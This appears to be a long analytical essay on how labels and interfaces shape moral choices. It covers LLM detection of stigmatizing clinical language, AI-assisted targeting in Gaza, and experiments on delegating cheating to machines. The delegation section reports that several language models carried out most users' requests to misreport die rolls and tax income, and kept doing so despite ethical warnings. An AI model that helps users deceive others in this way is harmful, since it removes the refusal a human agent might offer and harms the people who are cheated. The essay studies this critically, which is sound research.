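Settings can greatly affect how well a language model detects stigmatizing language in medical notes. In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026) ran two small Llama models on 3,643 notes without any special training and tried 12 combinations of settings. Accuracy ranged from 51.9 to 70.2 per cent, while calling every note neutral would have scored 51.1. At its best setting, the larger model caught 94.1 per cent of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged more than half of the neutral ones. Without examples, the smaller model wrongly flagged almost no notes but caught only 2 per cent of the stigmatizing ones. Adding six examples to the prompt helped in every case, and changing the temperature (the randomness of the output) made much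 less difference. Many errors occurred in long notes about complicated illnesses, where the models mistook neutral descriptions for judgments.

All the general-purpose models in these studies were small and several generations old. Chen and colleagues could not use the stronger commercial models because their data agreement prohibited sending hospital data to outside companies. Current models would probably do much better, but someone would still have to decide what counts as stigmatizing.

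Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025) argue in *From Context to Care* that this decision has no single correct answer. Patients, clinicians and communities disagree about which words are respectful, and so do people within the same group. The note also omits some relevant context, such as the doctor's tone of voice or the history between doctor and patient. The paper gives the example of a patient who mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies and a doctor who then records advice about the dangers of smoking. The recorded advice contains no offensive words, but it could be read as treating the patient's culture as a health problem.

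Clinicians may also feel that a detector is monitoring them. Haldar and colleagues stress that it should be used to raise awareness, not to punish anyone. Chen and colleagues worry that too many false alerts would make clinicians hesitant to describe patients accurately. The resulting vague records would also harm patients. If a doctor avoids mentioning missed doses, for example, the next doctor won't know why the treatment failed.

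### Rewriting a note

A model that can find stigmatizing language could presumably also replace it. Sethi and colleagues describe this as the next step, and want a system that corrects the language without changing the meaning. The notes about Mr R show how difficult that would be. Changing "narcotic" to "opioid" is easy, and so is deleting the mention of shoes. But a model can't change "appears to be in distress" to "is in obvious distress" without information about how Mr R looked, and changing "refuses his oxygen mask" to "is not tolerating the oxygen mask" replaces one account of events with another. In such cases, the person who was there would have to supply the missing information.

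As The Hospitalist points out, a doctor who stops disparaging patients in writing may be just as biased as before. The change would mainly benefit later readers, who would no longer pick up that bias from the record.

None of the studies described here tested whether rewriting real notes changes patients' care. The Johns Hopkins experiment comes closest, but it used one invented patient and a note with far more stigmatizing language than most. A trial could randomly assign some clinicians to see rewritten notes, with the originals one click away, and compare how quickly and how strongly they treated pain with how clinicians who saw only the originals did. It would also have to check the rewritten notes for errors, since a note that left out opioids a patient had already taken could lead a sympathetic doctor to give too much.

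## Targeting in Gaza and Iran: scores, site labels and a word for expected civilian deaths

A military targeting file can carry wording from one person to the next, much as a medical chart can carry a harsh phrase between clinicians. Software, analysts and commanders each add to the file, and whoever approves the strike may know the target only from it. The most detailed public accounts of such files come from Israeli officers who took part in the bombing of Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023. These officers made real lethal decisions, which no laboratory study can reproduce. But their accounts can't isolate the effect of wording, because nobody assigned mild terms to some officers and plain terms to others, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they describe.

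### What officers say a targeting file contained

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, describes an AI program of that name. It relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets, and it mostly covers the first weeks of the war.

The file began with a score from Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they seemed to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As with the COMPAS bands, a cut-off turned the score into a category, so a man just above it was labelled a suspected militant just like a man who scored 100. At its peak, the program had marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes.

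An officer then reviewed the name. The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. A man whom Lavender had marked wrongly would pass this check. The officers knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer, and being on the list did not always lead to a strike.

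According to The Conversation, a program called Where's Daddy? monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. Abraham's sources said the army usually bombed them at home, at night, because they were easier to find there. *The Dehumanization of ISR*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, quotes a soldier identified as B.: "We didn't go through them one by one".

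The last items were an estimate of how many civilians the strike would harm, which came from data-mining software according to the NZ Herald, and the maximum number of civilian deaths allowed. Fortune (2024) reported that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and Common Dreams reported that it had authorized more than 100 for a senior Hamas official. An officer then decided whether to approve the strike.

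An invented file with these items might read:

> Person 30518. Score 87. Location: home. NAZA: 14. Limit: 20. [Approve]

NAZA is the Hebrew acronym for "collateral damage", and here it means that planners expect the strike to kill 14 civilians. The file doesn't show who they are or what produced the 87, and it may not show who or what found the target. According to a former senior officer quoted in the NZ Herald, reports to the military's leaders did not show whether intelligence came from human analysts or from AI, which made a finding hard to evaluate. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language systems misunderstood important slang, and a commander who doesn't know that text came from a program has no particular reason to check it for such errors.

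The military answered in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database", that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both this account and the officers' account, software gathers the data and does the initial review. The accounts differ over whether a person then did any real analysis. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, doubts that anyone did, arguing in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the number of targets made proper verification impossible.

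### What the soldiers say about words, and what they say about orders

Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, made the documentary *NAZA* with the filmmaker Rachel Szor. It opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The directors say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers who worked behind screens (Abraham and Szor, 2026). They chose the title to criticize the military's term for expected civilian deaths, because they think it obscures both how many deaths the military expects and its intention to cause them.

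*The Language of Extermination* (Kampmark, 2026) explains that the acronym stands for *nezek agavi*. *Nezek* means damage, which can be to a wall as well as to a person, but the term has become a unit for counting people. Abraham told Reuters that a strike could sometimes involve "500 NAZA" (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). The English equivalent would be to report "500 collaterals".

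The soldiers' other reported remarks about language mostly concern their own work, not the people they killed. One called it a "mission", another compared it to a video game, and a third said it was "really fun". These examples come from *The moment a human life becomes 'collateral damage'* (Mushtaha, 2026), an essay by a writer who lived through the bombing of Gaza. The essay's strongest sentence about the acronym is that these are not human beings, they are NAZA. Mushtaha presents this as a sentiment that stayed with him after the film and doesn't attribute the words to anyone, so it isn't direct evidence that the label led soldiers to see people as less than human.

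*Why 'NAZA' terrifies Israel's liberal elite* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes a wider vocabulary among the soldiers, who speak of datasets, thresholds, target generation and optimization. In this language, a person who will be killed is at first an entry in a system. This resembles what Carol Cohn observed among nuclear strategists, whose language made some questions easy to ask and others hard. A team can discuss for hours whether a threshold is too high without anyone mentioning a family. But people who build and use software for harmless tasks, such as sorting photographs, talk in much the same way, so the vocabulary alone is little evidence of anyone's conscience.

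The testimony about orders and policy is more specific. In hundreds of cases, one officer knew that a family was going about its evening because he could hear a television, a prayer, a crying baby or a man talking to his wife. He then cleared the strikes. When the directors asked why, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." Other officers described no-go zones whose boundaries the army did not disclose to residents, and one of them said, "They have to learn with blood."

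The case of the officer who listened to the families counts against the idea that NAZA works by hiding the victims. If a label distances operators from people, its effect should shrink when they can hear those people, yet he heard them night after night and still gave clearance. He explained this by what he thought the army wanted, which is much closer to feeling permitted to approve the strikes than to feeling distant from the victims. Officers who saw only a number may have approved strikes even more readily than he did, but the film includes no comparison that could show this.

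The program name Where's Daddy? also makes the victims easy to picture, since it implies a child in the house. According to Reuters, officers said that the military could launch an airstrike once a child's phone picked up the words "daddy's home". Whoever named the program had evidently thought about families, and the name may have made the work feel like a joke, much as Mary Cummings feared that a cartoon dog would make missile planning feel like a game. An operator can therefore be aware of the victims and still treat the decision lightly, and plainer words for the dead would not obviously change that.

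The soldiers' accounts of the other parts of conscience are bleak. Reiff (2026), in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, writes that one soldier gave the people he killed "zero" consideration. Another recalled a commander offering to bring in a psychologist, and added that "there was really no need". None of the interviewees saw anyone refuse an order. Yet some told the directors that they had taken part in serious crimes, and several compared what they saw to earlier dehumanization, including the Holocaust. So at least some of them either came to feel responsible later or felt responsible all along without acting differently.

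The film is a limited source on this question. Its directors say they chose not to dwell on the soldiers' motives because they wanted to keep attention on the killing and its victims. The 24 soldiers also chose to speak, some from guilt or shame and others from pride in their work. Soldiers who felt nothing in particular, or who had quietly avoided such work, may have been less likely to come forward.

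### What testimony cannot separate

*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay by Ben Daniel (2026) published on 30 November, claims that "a person reduced to a data point is easier to kill" and that the process also lets officers see themselves as technicians. The causal claim is plausible, and the laboratory work on numbered woodlice is consistent with it, but most of the essay's own evidence concerns pressure from superiors. In one account it retells, the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. By 10 November the army reported 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. The 35-day total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014.

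Officers in those strike rooms saw a mild word on the screen. They also had a government demanding more targets, a commander who expected approvals, a rule that tolerated civilian deaths and a few seconds for each file. Many had friends or relatives among the dead of 7 October. Because they faced all of this at once, their own accounts can't show how they would have acted with the same orders and a different word.

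There is some indirect evidence that the term NAZA did not play a large role. The military calls it a standard term. If so, officers presumably also used it in quieter years, when they approved far fewer strikes, so its use alone can't explain the increase. It could still have made the increase easier to go along with. Public talk changed too. Reiff mentions politicians' message after October 2023 that there were "no innocents in Gaza", which directly denies the distinction between fighters and civilians without relying on the acronym.

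Several operators have said that the technology affected their feelings, but they did not attribute this to labels or other wording. An intelligence officer told The Guardian in 2024, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, so he saw the coldness partly as protection against revenge. A man conscripted into Israeli intelligence in 2000, whom the London Review of Books calls Avi, is more critical. He says technology always makes people feel disconnected from violence, but he calls it the "ultimate abdication of responsibility" to sit in an office and set the parameters within which an algorithm can allow civilians to be killed. Both men describe something like Cummings's moral buffer, but they disagree about whether it is good.

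Another explanation is speed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. An officer with 20 seconds for each name would have little time to think about the family, whatever the screen called them.

### The reply from the military and the film's critics

The Israeli military published a formal response to the film *NAZA* on 1 October 2026. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports the military's argument that "collateral damage" is a standard term in law-abiding militaries. The military also argues that the film treats a detailed procedure for estimating civilian harm as proof of indifference to civilians, although international law requires such assessments. On this view, the military estimates civilian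 deaths beforehand because it takes them seriously.

The response also denies several facts, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, sets out. According to the military:

- AI has never independently selected targets, and Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets;
- its binding directives have never automatically authorized strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander;
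- it has never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza that it expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that;
- it assesses the results of its strikes, and these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

The military argues that intelligence personnel see only the early stages of a long process. A witness may honestly remember a preliminary estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing about precautions that planners added later. Choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until a building empties could reduce an early estimate of 40 to a final estimate of 3. The military also objects that the film names no targets, dates or places that would allow anyone to check its claims, and that the filmmakers did not submit the allegations in advance or supply a copy afterwards. It therefore based its response on press reports, the filmmakers' own statements and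 the account of a representative who had watched a public screening.

This is a fair point about estimates, but it is less convincing about officers who say they gave the clearance themselves, since they would have been present near the end of the process. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the military called the most extreme allegation "completely false" and said that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role. However, Ben Daniel notes that the military is investigating how classified information reached the filmmakers, which suggests that at least some of the witnesses had access to real secrets, though not that everything they said is true.

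The two sides' statements about 500 deaths can't both be right, but their statements about the limit of 20 might be. The military's denial concerns what its binding directives said, while the officers describe what people did. Even if a directive required a fresh judgment for every strike, a tired analyst could learn within a week that anything under 20 would be approved. Checking this would require the directives, the strike files and the messages between officers from the same weeks.

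Guy Hazut raises a different objection in *‘NAZA’ puts the IDF on trial over Gaza* (2026). He argues that no serious judgment of the civilian toll can leave out Hamas's use of human shields and its 800 kilometres of tunnels. Hamas denies using civilians as shields. If Hazut is right, a high estimate may reflect where a fighter has chosen to be as well as the planner's lack of concern for civilians. But this objection concerns who is to blame for the expected deaths, and an officer still has to decide how to act on the estimate.

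### Does the number keep the dead in view?

Both sides accept that officers estimated civilian deaths before strikes, but they disagree about how the estimate affects the person who reads it. The military describes the estimate as a safeguard, a field on the form that forces someone to think about civilians. *Inside the killing machine* (Tahir, 2026) describes it as an allowance that somebody calculates and signs off in advance.

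The legal rule behind the estimate is proportionality. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Israel has not joined that treaty but accepts the rule. Let *e* be the number of civilians whom planners expect to kill and *a* the military advantage. Proportionality asks whether *e* is excessive for this particular *a*, and there is no formula for the answer. A fixed limit *L* asks something much easier:

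*e* ≤ *L*.

If the limit is 20 expected civilian deaths, strikes with estimates of 2 and 19 both pass. The 17 additional deaths do not affect the result, although they would matter a great deal in a judgment of proportionality. The limit also does not account for doubt about the target. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the man is not a militant, the military advantage is smaller on average and he may be an additional civilian death, but the estimate counts only the people around him.

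A limit can still protect people. Without one, an angry or hurried planner might accept almost any number of deaths. If strikes above the limit need a more senior officer's approval, the limit also forces a pause before the strikes expected to kill the most people. Armies have good reason to want a rule that a tired junior officer can follow. But the limit becomes a problem if officers stop treating 20 as the point where they must ask someone else and start treating any lower number as already approved. The same limit could have either effect, depending on what the officers' superiors praise and question.

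Strike records could show which of these happened, but interviews and public statements about directives can't. If officers weighed each case, the share of strikes they cancelled should rise gradually with the estimate and be lower for more important targets. If they used the limit as an allowance, that share would hardly vary between estimates of 2 and 19, then jump at 21. Approved estimates might also cluster just under 20, because a planner whose first estimate is 22 has a reason to recheck the figures.

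Officers who judged every file carefully would still miss the total number of expected deaths. Ben Daniel makes this point about the law of war, which applies to attacks one at a time. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and expects 8 civilian deaths in each, it expects to kill 8,000 civilians, but no officer approves a number larger than 8. Bandura would call this diffusion of responsibility. Replacing "8 NAZA" with "8 civilians" would not correct it, because the number would be just as small.

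The noun might affect how an officer feels about the 8. The Mr Jones experiment gives some reason to think that a count of people arouses more concern than a percentage, so a whole number of expected deaths is probably better than a "collateral risk of 0.3". But the count in that experiment referred to patients, while here it refers to damage. The protocol uses plainer language, listing "incidental loss of civilian life" separately from injury and from damage to objects. An officer who reads "expected civilian deaths: 8" has the same information as one who reads "NAZA: 8" and knows the term. If their decisions differed, the difference would be due almost entirely to the wording. Researchers could test this in a simulated strike, but testing it in a real one would be unethical.

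The term may have little effect on people who know it. An officer who enters a NAZA figure every night must know that it refers to deaths, because estimating deaths is the task. But to the public, "collateral damage" in a press statement suggests an accident, and a listener would not guess that a planner had written down a number beforehand. The directors' complaint that the term hides advance knowledge is therefore strongest for outsiders, since people in the strike room have that knowledge in writing.

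### False and outdated labels

NAZA is a euphemism for expected civilian deaths, and the officers know what it means. A false label, however, can lead even an operator with a sound conscience to do terrible harm. Lavender's errors are false labels of this kind. An officer who fully feels the moral weight of killing may still approve a strike on a "suspected militant" who is really a civil defence worker.

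Labels for places can also be wrong, often because nobody updates them. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli tool that used phone location data to monitor whether Gazans had left their homes. Journalists at a command centre in Beersheba saw it on large screens as a map of 620 sections, each coloured by how much of its population had left. The map also labelled hospitals, mosques and shelters, which could help officers keep civilians in mind. But a colour that means "mostly empty" can be correct and still leave out the few residents who stayed, particularly those whose phones are dead. It can also be out of date within an afternoon if families return. The military says its directives forbid officers from treating an evacuation warning as permission to strike without regard for civilians who remain.

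The clearest case of an outdated label comes from Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli bombing campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported that the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry held the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, but satellite images indicate that a barrier had separated it from the base for about ten years. Officers at US Central Command had prepared the coordinates with old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still classified the building as a military target.

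Softer or harsher wording would have made little difference in Minab, because "destroy the naval building" and "kill everyone in the naval building" are equally wrong about who was inside. The error could also have defeated the safeguard that the Israeli military describes, because an estimate of civilian deaths depends on what planners think a building is. If they believed this one held sailors, they would have expected few or no civilian deaths, and the low estimate would have reassured them. To protect the children inside, someone needed to compare the label with a recent photograph.

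The American military used AI during the campaign to process intelligence and prioritize targets, so people soon asked whether a program had chosen the school. The preliminary findings did not attribute the mistake to AI. Investigators were considering whether software had contributed, but officials told the newspaper that human error was more likely. An AI system that draws targets from the same database would repeat the mistake and might pass it on faster, with a score beside it. This risk is a reason to check such databases, though it doesn't show what happened in Minab.

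## Telling a machine to "maximize profit": controls that let people avoid naming the wrong

The outdated label in Minab described a building, and most of the wording in the other cases describes a person, a place or an action someone else proposed. Words also appear on the controls people use to tell a machine what they want. A benefits manager might set a program to "prioritise savings" without specifying whose payments to cut. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing whether such controls make people more willing to do wrong. Most used a task in which lying about a die roll earns a few extra cents.

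### Lying about a die

In the usual version of the task, participants roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers earn more money. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), for instance, used this version. Because the roll is private, nobody can prove that a particular report is false, but a group's reports can reveal cheating. If 600 people roll once each, about 100 should get a six. If 300 of them report a six, roughly 200 have lied.

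Köbis and colleagues showed the die on the participant's screen instead, so they could also identify individual lies. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent per point reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. People tend to be more honest in this version because they have less privacy. The sums are tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in the task is correlated with misconduct elsewhere, such as dodging fares and deceiving customers.

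### Rules, examples or a goal

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered the ten results themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Specified which number the machine should report for each face of the die | about 75% |
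| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven notches, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The machines were simple programs, not language models. Each notch on the dial set a target total, and the program changed rolls at random until they added up to it. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to use the machine. The shares were almost the same among those who did.

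Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while one who turns the dial has only asked for money and left the method to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to the difference between telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form and telling them to "minimize my tax burden" while ignoring how they do it. In Bandura's terms, the dial gives the act a mild name and lets the participant share responsibility with the machine.

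Some of the results fit this account less well. Writing rules leaves nothing vague, yet honesty still fell from 95 to about 75 per cent, which the researchers had not expected. Handing over the task may weaken honesty by itself, or people may find it easier to lie once in advance than ten times with the die in front of them. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes a later study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis of how delegating to AI changes social behaviour even when people keep full control over how the AI acts.

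The researchers also predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the controls were vague, but about half delegated whichever control they had. People may therefore use an excuse they are given without seeking one out. Participants' answers to questions about guilt and other moral emotions also showed no clear pattern, so the evidence for the explanation comes from their behavior, not their reported feelings.

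The figure of 15 per cent is also hard to interpret because only one of the seven notches counted as honest. Someone who picked a notch at random would have counted as a cheat 86 per cent of the time, about as often as the real participants did. Their choices probably weren't random, since the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead. But the 85 per cent who counted as cheats includes both people who chose the notch next to "maximize accuracy", for a few undeserved cents, and people who asked for ten sixes.

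### "Maximize profit" or "maximize cheating"

The dial may also have encouraged participants to choose profit. Those who wrote rules had to think of the lie themselves, whereas those with the dial found "maximize profit" among the researchers' options. They could reasonably conclude that profit was a legitimate aim, particularly in a study they had joined to earn money. Or they may not have known what the machine would do at the fifth notch. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with other labels, running from "not prioritize profit at all" to "fully prioritize profit", but these still presented the choice as one about profit.

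*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on 788 people with the same kind of dial. For half of them, the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Half of each group could also preview the machine's behavior at every notch in a table showing ten example rolls, the machine's report of each, and both totals.

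The preview did not reduce cheating. Participants used it, trying 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 among those without it, and it made their predictions of the machine's reports more accurate. But the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the preview is unlikely to have lowered the average by more than about a tenth of a notch, a much smaller difference than the labels made.

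| | "Accuracy" to "profit" | "Honesty" to "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Average setting (1 is fully honest, 7 is all sixes) | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose the fully honest setting | 11% | 30% |
| Chose all sixes | 31% | 20% |
| Average payment (35p if honest) | 51p | 46p |

The new labels reduced the undeserved part of the payment by about a third, from roughly 16p to 11p. One person in five still turned a dial all the way to the word "cheating".

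This experiment comes close to the test that could separate the three explanations of a label effect. If "profit" worked by leaving people uninformed about what the machine would do, the labels should have had less effect on participants who had seen the preview, but the experiment found no significant sign of that. The permission explanation fits better, because participants who saw "profit" rated a high setting as more acceptable (3.89 against 3.26) and felt more honest, although on average they had cheated more. The distance explanation has little support, since participants reported little guilt under either set of labels. However, participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have been defending what they had done.

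The result also slightly changes the original account by Köbis and colleagues, who emphasize that a vague goal lets people avoid specifying how the machine should cheat. Engelmann's participants with the preview could see exactly how it would cheat, and that didn't restrain them. They seem to have been trying to avoid naming the cheating more than knowing about it.

But "cheating" condemns the act as well as describing it, as "steal" did in the money game, so a participant could take it to mean that the researchers disapproved. The experiment did not include a plain description such as "report higher numbers than the die shows", so we don't know whether an accurate but neutral label would have had any effect. The experiment also changed the labels at both ends of the dial, and "maximize honesty" may have attracted people as much as "cheating" put them off.

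The group with the original labels is the closest thing to a replication of the dial result, but two of the researchers also worked on the original study. By November 2026, *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), an economic theory paper on how people's preferences evolve when AI agents act for them, had cited the result. The paper does not test the result again, and its model leaves out any effect of delegation on how bad people feel about behaving badly.

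### When people have to find the words themselves

People increasingly instruct machines in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial or as exact as a rule. In a third set of experiments, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write two short instructions for reporting the die rolls, one for a person and one for a chatbot. Based on what participants said they had intended, 25 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the 84 to 88 per cent with the dial.

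Participants could have written an instruction as vague as the dial, such as "get me as much as you can". But they cheated much less, which suggests that an interface has more influence when it supplies the convenient phrase than when it only leaves room for one. The comparison is loose because these participants had also watched videos showing honest and dishonest instructions. Independent raters, who saw only the text, judged 40 per cent of the instructions dishonest.

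The writers were not significantly more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask the person. In a similar experiment on tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a person 85.0 per cent, a statistically reliable but small difference.

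The larger difference was in how often people and language models complied with requests to cheat. The researchers passed the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. About half the people who received a request for full cheating refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money. Across the die and tax tasks, people fully carried out between 25 and 40 per cent of such requests. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Compliance did not depend on whether the writer had meant the instruction for a person or a machine.

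Köbis and colleagues then added one of three warnings to the models' instructions. The general warning stated that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity". The specific one stated that reporting the die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty. The third was a prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the background instructions that a developer writes or at the end of the user's message.

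The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the warnings, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating after every warning except the prohibition. Naming the act as dishonest usually wasn't enough to stop these three models. In the tax task, warnings in the user's message generally worked, except with Llama. But as Rahwan points out in the interview, a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add a sentence forbidding it.

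All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often current models would obey. The finding about people is likely to hold for longer. Staff can refuse an instruction, and an office loses that protection if it gives the instruction to a program that complies.

### Does the machine take the blame?

A vague control would be more tempting if it also protected people from others' anger. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested for such protection with 149 participants at a German university. They solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. The substitute was another person for some and an algorithm for others, and the algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the decision-maker's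 earnings by up to 40 units (four euros).

Participants were still fairly generous when the outcome was bad. In the algorithm group, decision-makers who failed on their own received an average of 8.53 units, while those who had relied on the algorithm received 12.96 (p = .041). In the other group, those who failed on their own received 7.29 and those who had relied on another person received 8.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the outcome was good, it made no significant difference who had done the work.

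Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The advantage of delegating was 4.43 units with the algorithm and 0.97 with a person. The claim depends on the difference between these figures, which they didn't test. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 for this difference of about 3.5 units, so it could well be due to chance. The failures in the study were also honest mistakes on puzzles, and someone who deliberately set a machine to cheat might get much less sympathy.

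Participants did not seem to expect any protection from blame. In the algorithm group 56 per cent delegated, compared with 46 per cent in the other group, which is not a significant difference. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate. Working with a machine doesn't always protect people from blame. In the loan-team studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people blamed the human more when the teammate was an AI.

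People delegate slightly more often when they can hide it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants playing economic games delegated 42 per cent of their decisions to AI when others could not see this, and 38 per cent when others could. Uncertainty about being caught can also matter. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people cheated more under a machine auditor than a human one when the rules for checking were ambiguous, but not when they were clear.

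An investigator may also find it hard to prove what someone meant by a vague setting. Rahwan points out that a log can record that a user asked a system to "maximize my profit", but not whether this was an innocent request or a veiled instruction to cheat. Köbis therefore suggests limiting goal-only instructions in fields such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. A company that keeps such a control could ask users to record what they would not accept in pursuit of the goal, so that an investigator could at least compare those limits with the outcome.

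### From a few cents to the "optimise" button

Suppose the benefits office's program has a setting that runs from "accuracy" to "savings". Like the participants who used the dial, the manager who chooses the setting can ask for a result without describing what the machine will do to achieve it. The experiments give some reason to expect that the manager would choose a harsher setting than if they had to write "cut payments to people who missed one appointment". The size of the effect is unknown because, unlike the participants, the manager gains no bonus from each cut, may have to answer to auditors and courts, and will see the consequences for months rather than minutes.

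It is also less clear that the manager is doing anything wrong. Reporting a six after rolling a one is a lie whatever the label, while cutting a payment may be lawful and even fair. An office is unlikely to label one end of its dial "maximize cheating", and it shouldn't if the cuts are justified. It could show the manager how many payments each setting would cut, but that resembles Engelmann's preview table, which did not reduce cheating. A table of cuts might do more in an office, because it would show losses to claimants, while Engelmann's showed people only their own gain.

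Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made people less selfish in a game about averting a shared loss. A manager who has to set a policy in advance might also treat claimants more consistently than one who decides each case as it comes, perhaps in a bad mood.

Unlike the manager, the officer who deals with case 4471 did not choose the goal and sees only a recommendation to "optimise support package". That makes the officer more like the people who received instructions from a stranger, about half of whom refused when plainly asked to cheat. But a manager's vague goal may reach the officer as an equally vague recommendation, with nothing plain enough to prompt a refusal. The experiments can't show whether people would refuse a vague request too. The closest evidence is the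 requests for partial cheating, which were often ambiguous, but the responses to them were too mixed to interpret.

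## AI advice in moral decisions: a bare verdict or a verdict with reasons

The officer who opens case 4471 sees a recommended action and a confidence of 0.82, but no reasons. A language model could easily add a paragraph of them, which might help the officer notice a harm or give the officer an excuse for it. Most research on AI advice in moral decisions doesn't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the words around it, but a few recent experiments come close.

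### Earlier findings: trolleys and simulated drone strikes

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. This was in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three of each kind and showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six before asking them to judge a trolley dilemma. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger in front of it. People usually approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

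In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. In the bridge version, most participants agreed with whichever argument they had read. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the argument to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, while only 67 per cent expected this of other people.

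These results come from the 767 participants (41 per cent) who could correctly name both the adviser and the advice. The researchers planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember advice probably paid attention to it, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. Every participant also saw a verdict together with arguments, so the experiment can't show which of the two changed their minds. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, but it did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant.

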